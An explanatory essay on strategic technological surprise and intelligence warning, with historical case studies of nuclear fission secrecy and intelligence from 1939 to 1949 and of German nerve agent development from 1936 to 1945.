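# Strategic surprise from scientific breakthroughs and how states try to see it coming

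## What technological surprise is and how states watch for it

A technological surprise is a development in technology that invalidates the assumptions behind a state's defence plans. An air force may assume that its radar will detect approaching bombers, or a navy that its submarines can stay hidden. If a rival finds a way round such an assumption, equipment and training that took decades to develop can lose much of their value. Governments therefore employ people to look for early signs. Scientific and technical intelligence is the branch of intelligence that assesses foreign science, technology and weapons. Technology warning is the narrower job of telling decision-makers about a possible technological surprise while they can still act. National Intelligence University (2024) describes warning as communication meant to prompt a response, so detecting a threat without reporting it does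 not count as warning.

A state can know the science and still be surprised. During the Second World War, German engineers tested chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar when aircraft drop them. Germany stopped the project, fearing that the British would hear of it and develop a countermeasure. The British went ahead with their own chaff and used it against German radar. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) retells the story from the naval strategist Michael Handel, who concluded that it is safer to assume the enemy knows as much as oneself.

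### Four types, and a stricter test

At a 2009 symposium of US commanders, intelligence staff and scientists, the participants soon found that they had no standard definition of the term. The sponsor, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which is the Pentagon's own intelligence service, offered four types. The National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* records them:

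- **Breakthrough:** a major advance in science or engineering, which is rare. The 2026 National Academies report gives stealth aircraft, which the United States developed to get past Soviet radar.
- **Secret progress revealed:** at the end of the Cold War the United States learned that the Soviet Union had never stopped making biological agents, despite a pledge more than 21 years old.
- **Faster progress than expected:** the symposium's example was North Korea's nuclear programme.
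- **Novel use of existing technology:** the hijackers of 11 September 2001 used airliners as weapons.

These types overlap. Stealth was a breakthrough for the engineers who achieved it but secret progress to everyone else. The types are still useful because each needs different people to watch for it. A physicist may recognise a breakthrough, but exposing a secret programme usually takes a spy or a defector, and none of them is especially well placed to think of an airliner being used as a missile.

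In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, published in May 2026 by the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain such as defence or the economy, and so requires a major response. It must also surprise a decision-maker responsible for policy in the area, so a development that specialists saw coming for years can still qualify. Like the DIA's scheme, theirs includes breakthroughs, early arrival and novel uses. They add surprises that come later in a technology's life, such as unexpectedly fast adoption and the slow secondary effects of an invention like the printing press. Their framework has no separate category for secret progress, and they think the emergence of a technology is less likely to surprise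 anyone now that so much research is open.

The stricter test is useful because it excludes a great deal. A foreign missile that flies somewhat farther than expected fits the DIA's third type, but it would fail the Hoover test unless it upset the plans of the state facing it. If a surprise becomes strategic through the response to it, however, policymakers have some discretion over what counts, a weakness that Langan Riekhof and Lin partly concede. If the test is taken literally, a dangerous breakthrough that ministers ignored would not qualify until the damage forced them to react.

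### From discovery to fielded weapon

A military pathway is the series of steps that turns a discovery into a weapon. Someone has to recognise the military use, demonstrate it, engineer the weapon, produce it, and develop the training and doctrine for using it. A pathway is hidden if a state keeps it secret, or if it lies in open science but nobody has recognised it. Analysts look for indicators, which are observable signs that someone is moving along a pathway.

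A university laboratory might find a crystal unusually sensitive to faint heat. At first the indicators are papers, conference talks and perhaps a patent. Then somebody realises that the crystal could guide a missile towards an engine. That realisation may leave no trace, though a research group that suddenly stops publishing deserves closer attention. To demonstrate the idea, the laboratory needs money and people, so the indicators are job advertisements, military grants and orders for specialised instruments. Engineers then have to build a missile seeker that survives vibration and cold, which requires outdoor test sites, flight trials and closed airspace, and satellites can see some of this activity. Production requires factory construction and bulk purchases of materials. Finally, the armed forces must learn to use the weapon, so they hold exercises, write manuals and form new units.

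Early indicators are easy to collect, but nearly all of them have harmless explanations, since the same crystal might go into a medical scanner. Later indicators are much harder to explain away, but by the time they appear, the rival has done most of the work.

The DIA borrowed its terms for this progression from weather forecasting. The National Research Council's *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005) describes the four levels. At "Futures", analysts draw up a roadmap for a technology and decide which observables would show progress. At "Watch", they monitor publications and other communications for breakthroughs. The level rises to "Warning" only when observables indicate a prototype, and to "Alert" when an identified adversary has an operational capability.

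Whether that is soon enough depends on lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the moment the capability matters. If a rival will field a weapon in eight years and a countermeasure takes ten years to build, a warning today leaves a two-year gap. Participants at the 2009 symposium put the procurement cycle for major new US systems at around 20 years, while most technical intelligence effort went into the next five. The military commands saw little value in 20-year forecasts because they were so uncertain. The National Research Council committee liked the four levels because they avoid predicted dates, which it called almost invariably inaccurate. That is sensible, but planners need an estimated date to work out the lead time.

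The committee expected few real technologies to climb the levels in order, as the crystal does. Infrared detection moved back and forth between science and engineering for decades. The German military had crude lead sulphide detectors during the Second World War, but practical devices that could form images came only after the transistor and a long period of further work.

Some pathways are so short that they leave almost nothing to see. A roadside bomb made from a mobile phone, for example, has no laboratory or test range to photograph. The committee graded technologies by how hard they are for an adversary to exploit. The easiest are on sale to anyone and take little skill. The next grade needs an investment of between hundreds of dollars and a few hundred thousand, and the hardest needs millions to billions, which generally means a state. Expensive programmes employ many people and are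 harder to conceal. At a second symposium, in 2010, many participants thought that complex projects were difficult to keep secret because their scientists come out of a tightly connected university system, according to the National Academies' *Considering Surprise*. The Soviet biological programme is a strong reason not to rely on that.

Analysts can choose the wrong indicators because they tend to ask how their own country would build the weapon and then look for those steps. This is called mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will reason and act as they would. The participants in 2009 worried that it biased Western analysts towards formal development programmes and away from improvised solutions.

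### Missed warnings and false alarms

A watcher can fail to warn of a capability that arrives, or can raise a false alarm about one that does not arrive or does not matter. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on imperfect evidence, explains why it is hard to reduce both errors. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, accuracy depends on how well the evidence distinguishes cases where the answer is yes from cases where it is no, and separately on how cautious the judge is about saying yes.

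In a hypothetical example, analysts follow 1,000 foreign research programmes, ten of which will lead to important weapons. They score each programme for how threatening it looks. The scores of the 990 harmless programmes form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the ten dangerous ones form a curve of the same shape with an average of 1.5, so the two curves overlap. The analysts issue a warning whenever a score exceeds a threshold *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, the false alarm rate is 1 − Φ(*t*) and the miss rate is Φ(*t* − 1.5). Raising *t* therefore lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate.

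| Threshold *t* | Dangerous programmes missed, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 495 | about 2% |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 224 | about 3% |
| 1.5 | 5.0 | 66 | about 7% |

Even the strictest threshold in the table produces 13 false alarms for every correct warning, because dangerous programmes are so rare. Only better evidence reduces both misses and false alarms. For example, if better evidence raises the average score of the ten dangerous programmes to 2.5, a threshold of 1.25 misses about one of them and raises about 105 false alarms.

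The cause of a warning failure matters because moving the threshold for raising an alarm does not fix a misunderstanding of the evidence. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, applied signal detection theory to intelligence analysis. The introduction to the same National Academies volume describes how he used it to examine the attacks of 11 September and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, distinguishing a decision rule that leans towards false alarms from a failure to understand the evidence.

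Waiting for more evidence makes a warning more likely to be right but leaves less time to act on it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study that revisits Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst's central choice as whether to alert the decision-maker now or wait until more is known.

False alarms also damage the warnings that follow. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely than it did in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May, and he complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers. The political scientist Richard Betts reports this in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He also repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted of having been wrong only twice. Nearly all of the official's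 forecasts were correct, but he failed to predict either world war.

It is also hard to score the people who do give warnings. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cites the observation that most successful warnings look like false alarms, because they give leaders time to avert the threat.

### Signals, noise and disbelief

The best-known account of why warning fails comes from Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she examined the information American officials had before the Japanese attack of December 1941. Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, summarise her finding that the relevant information was there, but buried under a mass of irrelevant material. She called the clues that pointed to the attack "signals" and everything else "noise". Signals that look unmistakable in hindsight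 were ambiguous at the time, and there was good evidence for all the wrong interpretations.

Science is at least as noisy. The National Research Council committee remarked that anyone can list technologies that will matter militarily, but it is hard to pick out the few that would greatly change the military balance if an enemy had them.

Betts argued in 1978 that the major intelligence failures were due primarily to leaders' psychology, and that the authorities "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". In *Surprise Attack* (1982), he applied the argument to the wars of the mid-twentieth century. Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941, but believed he could prevent it by avoiding any defensive measure that might look provocative. On this view, collecting more intelligence would not have helped much. Betts was also sceptical of organisational cures, including appointing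 a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing opinion.

The quality of a warning can remain in dispute for decades. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army War College article, cites the view that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam and that leaders failed to recognise it. Langan Riekhof and Lin partly blame the analysts, who detected a build-up but did not expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday.

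Betts's argument fits scientific surprise only in part. The leaders in Betts's cases doubted that armies they knew about would attack. A minister who hears about a new physical effect has to believe in a weapon that nobody has built, possibly while physicists disagree. In *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, Bar (2025), a former Israeli intelligence officer, distinguishes surprises that come from a known threat from those that lay outside anything the service had thought possible. He puts the atomic bombing of Japan in the second group because Japan, though it knew of the technology, had judged a bomb infeasible. In such a case there may be no correct estimate for leaders to dismiss. Ikani's scheme can account for both kinds of failure because it grades a warning separately on the analysis, on its passage through the bureaucracy and on how decision-makers received it.

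### Who watches in the United States

A state can respond to the risk of technological surprise in three broad ways. It can watch others, try the science itself to learn what is possible, or prepare to adapt to what it fails to foresee. Most states do some of each, and the institutions for watching are the oldest and most formal.

In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency has been central to this work. In 2005 its Technology Warning Division was responsible for giving the "earliest possible warning" of developments that could undermine American military pre-eminence, though it did not cover weapons of mass destruction. The armed services also run their own technical intelligence centres. From 1978 to 2011 the federal government had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, whose job was to alert leaders to developments of major concern.

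People outside these offices hold much of the relevant knowledge. In 2003 the DIA approached the National Research Council for access to scientists in universities and laboratories, and its director wanted most of the resulting work unclassified so that the two communities could talk. Six years later the symposium participants still thought the arrangement was failing. They said that the number of technical intelligence analysts with postgraduate science degrees had fallen by a factor of five in recent decades, and that companies and universities did not generally pass on what they knew about threatening developments.

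## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1949, as seen from outside

Nuclear fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus into lighter ones. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Germany, found that neutrons, the uncharged particles in the nucleus, could split uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained the result in papers in the British journal *Nature*. The news spread rapidly, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Fission*. On 25 January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, wrote to an acquaintance about a "very sensational new development". Any government whose physicists read the journals could have known as much about fission as any other.

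### Why the number of neutrons mattered

A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus may release other neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Some neutrons are always lost because they escape from the uranium or other atoms absorb them. If each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction *f* of them cause another fission, each generation of fissions is *k* = ν × *f* times as large as the one before. Over 100 generations, 1,000 fissions grow to almost 14 million if *k* is 1.1, but dwindle to nothing if *k* is 0.9.

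If ν were 1 or less, *k* could never rise above 1 and fission would be useless as a source of energy. If ν is 2, more than half of the neutrons must cause another fission, but if it is 3.5, about 29% is enough. The value of ν therefore determined whether a large release of energy was possible at all, but not whether anyone could build a bomb. Many leading physicists doubted that anyone could, partly because they imagined a device containing tons of natural uranium.

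The measurement was difficult. The historian Spencer Weart, drawing on private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), found only two groups doing this kind of experiment in early 1939. Frédéric Joliot led one in Paris, and Szilard worked with the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi in the other, at Columbia University in New York. Joliot's team and Fermi both mistakenly believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question. This weakened the case for secrecy, since there is little point in hiding something that everyone is about to discover.

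### Szilard's campaign and Joliot's refusal

Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that scientists should share dangerous results only within Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected little support, because many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

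When Szilard raised secrecy again in January 1939, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. In effect, they disagreed about how likely a danger had to be to justify an alarm.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning the subject. No cable came, so in mid-March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

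The Columbia group had also found that fission releases neutrons, and put the number at about two per fission, though the true value is about 2.5. On 15 March German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to hold back the Columbia papers. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left, but Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission.

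At the end of March Szilard and his friends cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined, although he doubted that anyone could keep truly important results from military experts.

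Joliot refused to delay publication, cabling "My opinion is to publish now". He believed in open science, and he feared losing priority and the money he needed to develop nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. An American news agency had made matters worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already published the French result. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), Henry Smyth's official American account, attributes the refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Weart's longer list of motives is more convincing because it draws on the recollections of Joliot's team.

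On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Soviet physicists may have approached their Academy of Sciences for the same reason.

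Weart calls this a disastrous failure for Szilard. Open publication gave technology warning to every capable state at once. It helped start official research in Germany, but also in Britain, where scientists later made the case for a bomb that persuaded Washington to explore one.

### The American journals close

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States and the Soviet Union kept publishing. Szilard hoped that the American government's new uranium committee would impose secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its rare meetings suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

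Physicists had already begun to withhold their research. Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his calculations on a nuclear reactor, a machine that sustains a controlled chain reaction. He also persuaded a doctoral student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a thesis already in proof. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Turner, who had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb, agreed to delay publication.

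On 15 June 1940, however, the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner predicted but had not seen any connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin took the opportunity to propose to journal editors that authors submit papers on fission to his committee, which would release the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a limited number of researchers. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

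By then a foreign reader could know that fission released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible, and that the form of uranium that mattered was the rare uranium-235. The practical routes to a bomb remained unpublished. In Britain that spring, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had worked out that a bomb would need far less uranium-235 than anyone had supposed. Part of their reasoning was already public. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that the calculation built on a paper Peierls had published in a Cambridge journal after some hesitation. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the same paper and also arrived at a small quantity, but the German invasion of June 1941 prevented them from publishing their result.

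### The graphite measurement

One result that the Americans withheld may have affected the war. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons, so graphite would work. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, took Szilard's side, and Fermi gave way.

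Later that year German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed a substantial number of neutrons. They gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. If the American value had been published, they would have had a reason to check their own. Weart writes only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

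His caution is justified, because a correct measurement would have removed only one obstacle. Historians still disagree about why Germany did not build a bomb. As Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the writer Thomas Powers argues that Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, knew how much material a bomb required and hid what he knew. Others think that Heisenberg got the amount wrong, and Peierls, his former assistant, said he was bad at arithmetic. An intermediate view is that he never tried to work it out. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg requested so little money that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious.

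In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* (1967), an article for the Central Intelligence Agency's classified journal, Henry Lowenhaupt judged that by the end of the war the Germans were just short of a self-sustaining reaction with heavy water. He blamed poor coordination and "paltry official backing". Graphite might have given them a working reactor sooner. But Holloway cites an estimate that the whole German project had about 1,000 people, while the Soviet one employed more than 600,000 by 1951. A project as small as Germany's could hardly have gone from a reactor to a bomb before the war ended. The American secret probably delayed the German project, but there is little reason to think that it prevented a German bomb.

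### What Soviet observers made of the missing papers

Soviet scientists had seen the military possibility before the American papers disappeared. In February 1941 V. A. Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, wrote to the defence commissar that a chain reaction appeared feasible. Maslov (1941), in *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, based this on numerous recent papers in the open literature, "most of them published abroad". According to Vladimir Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a history based on Russian publications, officials had practically ignored a proposal for a uranium weapon from Maslov and two colleagues the year before. Most Soviet experts thought a practical use of atomic energy was at least 15 to 20 years away, but the first American bomb came four and a half years after Maslov wrote.

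In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron, and they reported it in the *Physical Review*. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, says this important paper practically vanished from public view after it appeared. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Flyorov trained as an air force engineer. When he looked through the foreign journals, he found that papers on fission had stopped appearing in America, Britain and Germany, and he concluded that those countries were secretly working on the bomb.

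His reasoning was sound because he knew how many papers to expect. Fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics, and so many laboratories were unlikely to have all lost interest. Breit's committee had passed some papers as harmless, but evidently too few to disguise the gap, so the censorship itself revealed that there were results worth hiding.

But silence in the journals could also have meant that war had taken physicists away from fundamental research, as it had in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists stopped working on fission in June 1941 and moved to tasks such as protecting ships from magnetic mines. A foreign analyst who applied Flyorov's reasoning to Soviet journals that winter would have raised a false alarm. Flyorov was right about Britain and the United States, but only partly right about Germany, which had a research project but decided against a full effort to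 build the bomb. The same kind of inference later misled the Germans about Allied nerve agents. Even a correct inference from silence cannot show how far a rival has got or which method it has chosen.

Flyorov wrote to leading physicists and officials, with little effect, and then to Stalin. A 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books dates the letter to Stalin to April 1942. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Shamberg concludes that the letter was not decisive, although popular accounts sometimes credit it with starting the Soviet project.

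Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific and technical collection for Soviet foreign intelligence, also noticed the missing papers and was in a better position to act. He ordered his officers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out where the uranium research was taking place. Asking spies to follow up is probably the best use of such an ambiguous indicator, since it takes little effort and they can supply what the journals leave out.

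In the autumn of 1941 Soviet agents in London passed on a secret British committee's conclusion that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Moscow did nothing at first. German armies were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the information. Stalin was sceptical too. More reports followed, some of them about German work, and on 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive to investigate whether a uranium bomb was possible. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, also attribute the Kremlin's change of mind to secret reports. The absence of fission papers from journals pointed in the same direction, but the leadership acted only after receiving stolen documents, and nearly a year after the first report from London.

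### The American estimate of 1948

After the war the United States had to judge the Soviet project from outside, and it was poorly prepared to do so from published research. Since the mid-1930s Soviet physicists had published mostly in Soviet journals, which few people translated. Shamberg presumes that Western physicists knew little of their progress.

On 6 July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), sent President Truman a short memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948). It gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a first Soviet bomb, though it considered that date only "remotely possible", and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence staffs of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force agreed.

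The CIA admitted that it could not determine the Soviet project's exact status, and it filled the gaps with American, British and Canadian experience. This is close to mirror-imaging, and it left out two Soviet advantages. Soviet engineers knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and they had detailed reports from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for them inside the American project. The agency had also learned that in the summer of 1947 the Soviet leadership was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress, which seemed to support a late date. That information was badly out of date by the time Truman received the memorandum, because the first Soviet reactor for producing plutonium had started up in June 1948.

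Western intelligence had good indicators. As Lowenhaupt recounts, American and British officers traced German scientists whom the Soviet Union had recruited, largely by intercepting their letters home. They learned that a factory in East Germany had orders to produce 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to make uranium metal. The CIA's agents then obtained a shipping document for three wagonloads addressed to Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. This proved that a uranium factory existed and implied that the Soviet Union was at least trying to build a large reactor.

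The officers had no measure of how far the reactor had progressed. British analysts did not locate one group of the German scientists, near the plutonium site in the Urals, until 1951. They did so partly by comparing the weather described in the scientists' letters with Soviet weather charts. The CIA also made poor use of the intelligence it had. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode, writes that its analysts failed to consider the calcium reports.

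### The test and its discovery

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949 in Kazakhstan and did not announce it. An atmospheric nuclear explosion scatters radioactive debris, which the wind can carry for thousands of kilometres. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected some of this debris on filters, and technicians found the radioactivity after it landed. This was the 112th alert from the American detection system, and the previous 111 all had natural causes, such as earthquakes.

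The Air Force sent up more flights, the Navy analysed rainwater, and laboratories measured the age and composition of the debris. British aircraft also found traces after a warning from Washington. Without the warning they might have missed important evidence, because their next routine flight was not due until 14 September. On 9 September Hillenkoetter told Truman of "abnormal radio-active contamination" over the northern Pacific, and his leading hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to Burr (2019). Eleven days later his analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

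The Air Force detected the test because it had not waited until 1953, the date in the estimates, to have a system ready. General Eisenhower had assigned it the job in September 1947, and an interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949.

### How wrong the estimate was

In October 1949 Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months". Many later accounts put it at five years. Langan Riekhof and Lin, for example, cite the July 1948 memorandum and write that the test came "at least five years earlier" than intelligence estimates had anticipated. Neither figure matches the memorandum, since the test came about ten months before its earliest date and three years and ten months before its most probable one. Hillenkoetter was using the earliest date, which his agency had thought barely possible.

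The larger figure may come from confusing two intervals. The memorandum's most probable date was five years after the memorandum, but less than four years after the test. The figure may also come from a looser comparison with what policymakers had assumed. In a foreword to Shamberg's study, Colonel Raymond Franck says that early American plans for containing the Soviet Union implied that a usable Soviet nuclear capability was about a decade away. He calls the test "at least five years too early for Western comfort". That may fairly describe the strategic shock, but it does not measure the error in the intelligence estimate.

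### Lead time at each stage

The table shows the time left until the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945 for the American bomb, and until the test of August 1949 for the Soviet bomb.

| Date | What an outside state could know | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| April 1939 | Any reader of *Nature*: a chain reaction is plausible | 6 years 3 months |
| October 1941 | Moscow, from stolen papers: British experts think a bomb is feasible | 3 years 10 months |
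| April 1942 | Moscow, from missing papers: others are probably working in secret | 3 years 4 months |
| July 1948 | Washington: a Soviet project exists, with a first bomb most likely in 1953 | under 14 months |
| July 1949 | Washington: 1953 is still the most likely date | under 7 weeks |
| September 1949 | Washington, from air samples: a test has probably taken place | none; the test was 5 days earlier |

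Whether these intervals were long enough depends on what a state could do with them. The Soviet Union took four years to test a bomb after Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945. The stolen British papers had therefore arrived just about early enough for it to build a bomb as soon as the United States did, but only if a country fighting for survival could have spared the resources. The publications of 1939 left ample time, but they gave governments little reason to spend heavily on a bomb that most physicists thought remote.

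The American estimate overstated how much time was left before the first Soviet atomic test. In July 1948 officials could believe the test was five years away, or two at worst, when it was less than 14 months away. A year later they thought they had four years, when they had less than seven weeks.

The air samples came too late to give the United States warning of the test, but they gave it warning of the arsenal that followed. According to Burr, the Soviet armed forces could still deliver only a few bombs at the end of 1951, and large-scale production began in 1953. Detection therefore came more than two years before the Soviets could deliver more than a few bombs. In April 1950 an interagency report, NSC 68, called for a massive increase in military spending. The political effects came sooner. Burr argues that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South,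 which began in June 1950, less than ten months after the test.

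## German nerve agents, 1936 to 1945

Germany's nerve agents became secret almost as soon as a chemist discovered them and stayed secret for more than eight years, whereas physicists published the discovery of fission before anyone tried to hide it. Nerve agents are poisons that disrupt signals from nerves to muscles and organs, and can kill by stopping breathing. They came out of a search for better insecticides, work that foreign intelligence services had little reason to watch.

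### From insecticide to state secret

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company I.G. Farben, wanted an insecticide that would kill weevils in grain silos, according to an article in The New York Review of Books. On 23 December 1936 he made a compound that killed insects in tiny doses but was also extremely poisonous to people. A spilled drop narrowed his pupils, gave him a headache and made it hard for him to breathe.

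A Reich ordinance of 1935 obliged I.G. Farben to report the discovery to the War Office, according to *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, a medical review. Without the rule, the company might have abandoned the product. Because army specialists saw what civilian chemists had found, recognising a military use did not depend on luck. According to von Hippel (2022), an environmental health scientist and author of a history of chemicals, the head of the army's gas protection laboratory grasped the compound's potential at once. It became known as tabun. In December 1938 Schrader found an even more poisonous agent, sarin. The High Command ordered a tabun factory in 1939, and it began operating in 1942.

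Schmaltz (2017) reports in *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany* that the army employed more than 1,000 people at three chemical warfare centres. Its Gas Protection Laboratory occupied the citadel at Spandau, which hid 450 employees from public view. Despite its defensive name, the laboratory also studied new weapons. At the tabun factory in Dyhernfurth, near Breslau, the Germans forced concentration camp prisoners to work with too little protection. Many suffered severe damage to their health, and accidents killed some workers.

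Many people knew that something poisonous was being made, but very little about it appeared in the open literature. Tabun had not been the subject of a series of papers whose sudden end could have alerted foreign readers. In September 1939 Hitler boasted of new weapons against which there was no defence, but he could have been referring to almost any weapon. Historians also have limited evidence, because the military agencies and companies involved began systematically destroying their records in the autumn of 1944.

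### Rumours the Allies discounted

Some word of the weapon got out. On 18 June 1942 the US War Department published the first issue of its intelligence bulletin, Tactical and Technical Trends. One item, *Nerve Gas* (1942), relayed unconfirmed reports from various sources that the Germans had used a "Nerve Gas" in Russia. The Chemical Warfare Service, the army branch responsible for gas, added that American chemists knew of no such agent that would be practical to make. It was investigating only because the rumours persisted.

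The reports were right that Germany had a nerve agent but wrong that it had used one in Russia. An officer who looked for gas casualties on the Russian front and found none could reasonably have dismissed the whole story. The Chemical Warfare Service gave a worse reason for doubt, treating what American chemists knew as a guide to what German chemists could do, which is close to mirror-imaging. It also underrated what was possible, because a British chemist, Bernard Saunders, had already made a related compound that could incapacitate or kill. Comparing the effects described in the rumours with those of the British compound might have shown that the rumours were at least plausible.

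According to *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allied intelligence frequently received reports of new German agents with "astounding properties", but officers rated these reports low in reliability. SIPRI also describes some complacency about new German agents and a "curious fixation" on one other poison that the Allies thought Germany might have developed.

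The Americans were also badly organised for the job. *The Chemical Warfare Service*, the US Army's official history (Kleber and Birdsell, 1966), says that the army's intelligence staff could not meet the demand for technical intelligence until late in the war. The British and the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime spy agency, supplied more direct information, but it was fragmentary and misleading. Before the invasion of France, for instance, intelligence agencies reported stocks of German poison gas there, but Allied troops found none until they reached Germany. Believing more of the rumours would also have meant more false alarms like this one.

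In April 1945, almost three years after the bulletin, Allied forces captured the first tabun weapons. Many Allied experts still thought little of the new agent and recognised its importance only after they discovered the German work on sarin. The Allies had missed large stocks of tabun. In 1955 and 1956 Britain sank 13,000 tons of captured tabun bombs at sea.

### What Ambros told Hitler

The Allies did not believe that Germany had nerve agents, and some Germans wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. The best-known evidence of the German belief concerns a meeting with Hitler on 15 May 1943. Otto Ambros, the I.G. Farben chemist who had built the tabun factory, attended with the armaments minister, Albert Speer. Ambros described the meeting after the war as a defendant before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal.

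By Ambros's account, Hitler was disappointed that Germany was producing less than half of what the General Staff wanted for most types of gas. Hitler asked, "What is the other side doing?" Ambros replied that other countries could perhaps make more mustard gas, the blistering agent used in the First World War. Hitler said that Germany at least had a monopoly in tabun. Ambros answered that he had "justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known abroad". He said that a publication had described tabun as early as 1902 and that both tabun and sarin appeared in patents. He thought that if Germany used them, other countries would soon copy them and make far more.

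Ambros did not mention American journals in this account. SIPRI calls the story about them "often quoted" and takes it from a 1968 history by Frederic Brown. In this story, the Germans noticed that the Americans had stopped referring publicly to insecticide research and concluded that the Americans had found nerve agents too. In fact the Americans were hiding their development of the insecticide DDT. Von Hippel connects the story to Ambros, but says only that the missing publications "may have led" him to his mistake. Von Hippel also points out that the Germans already knew about DDT.

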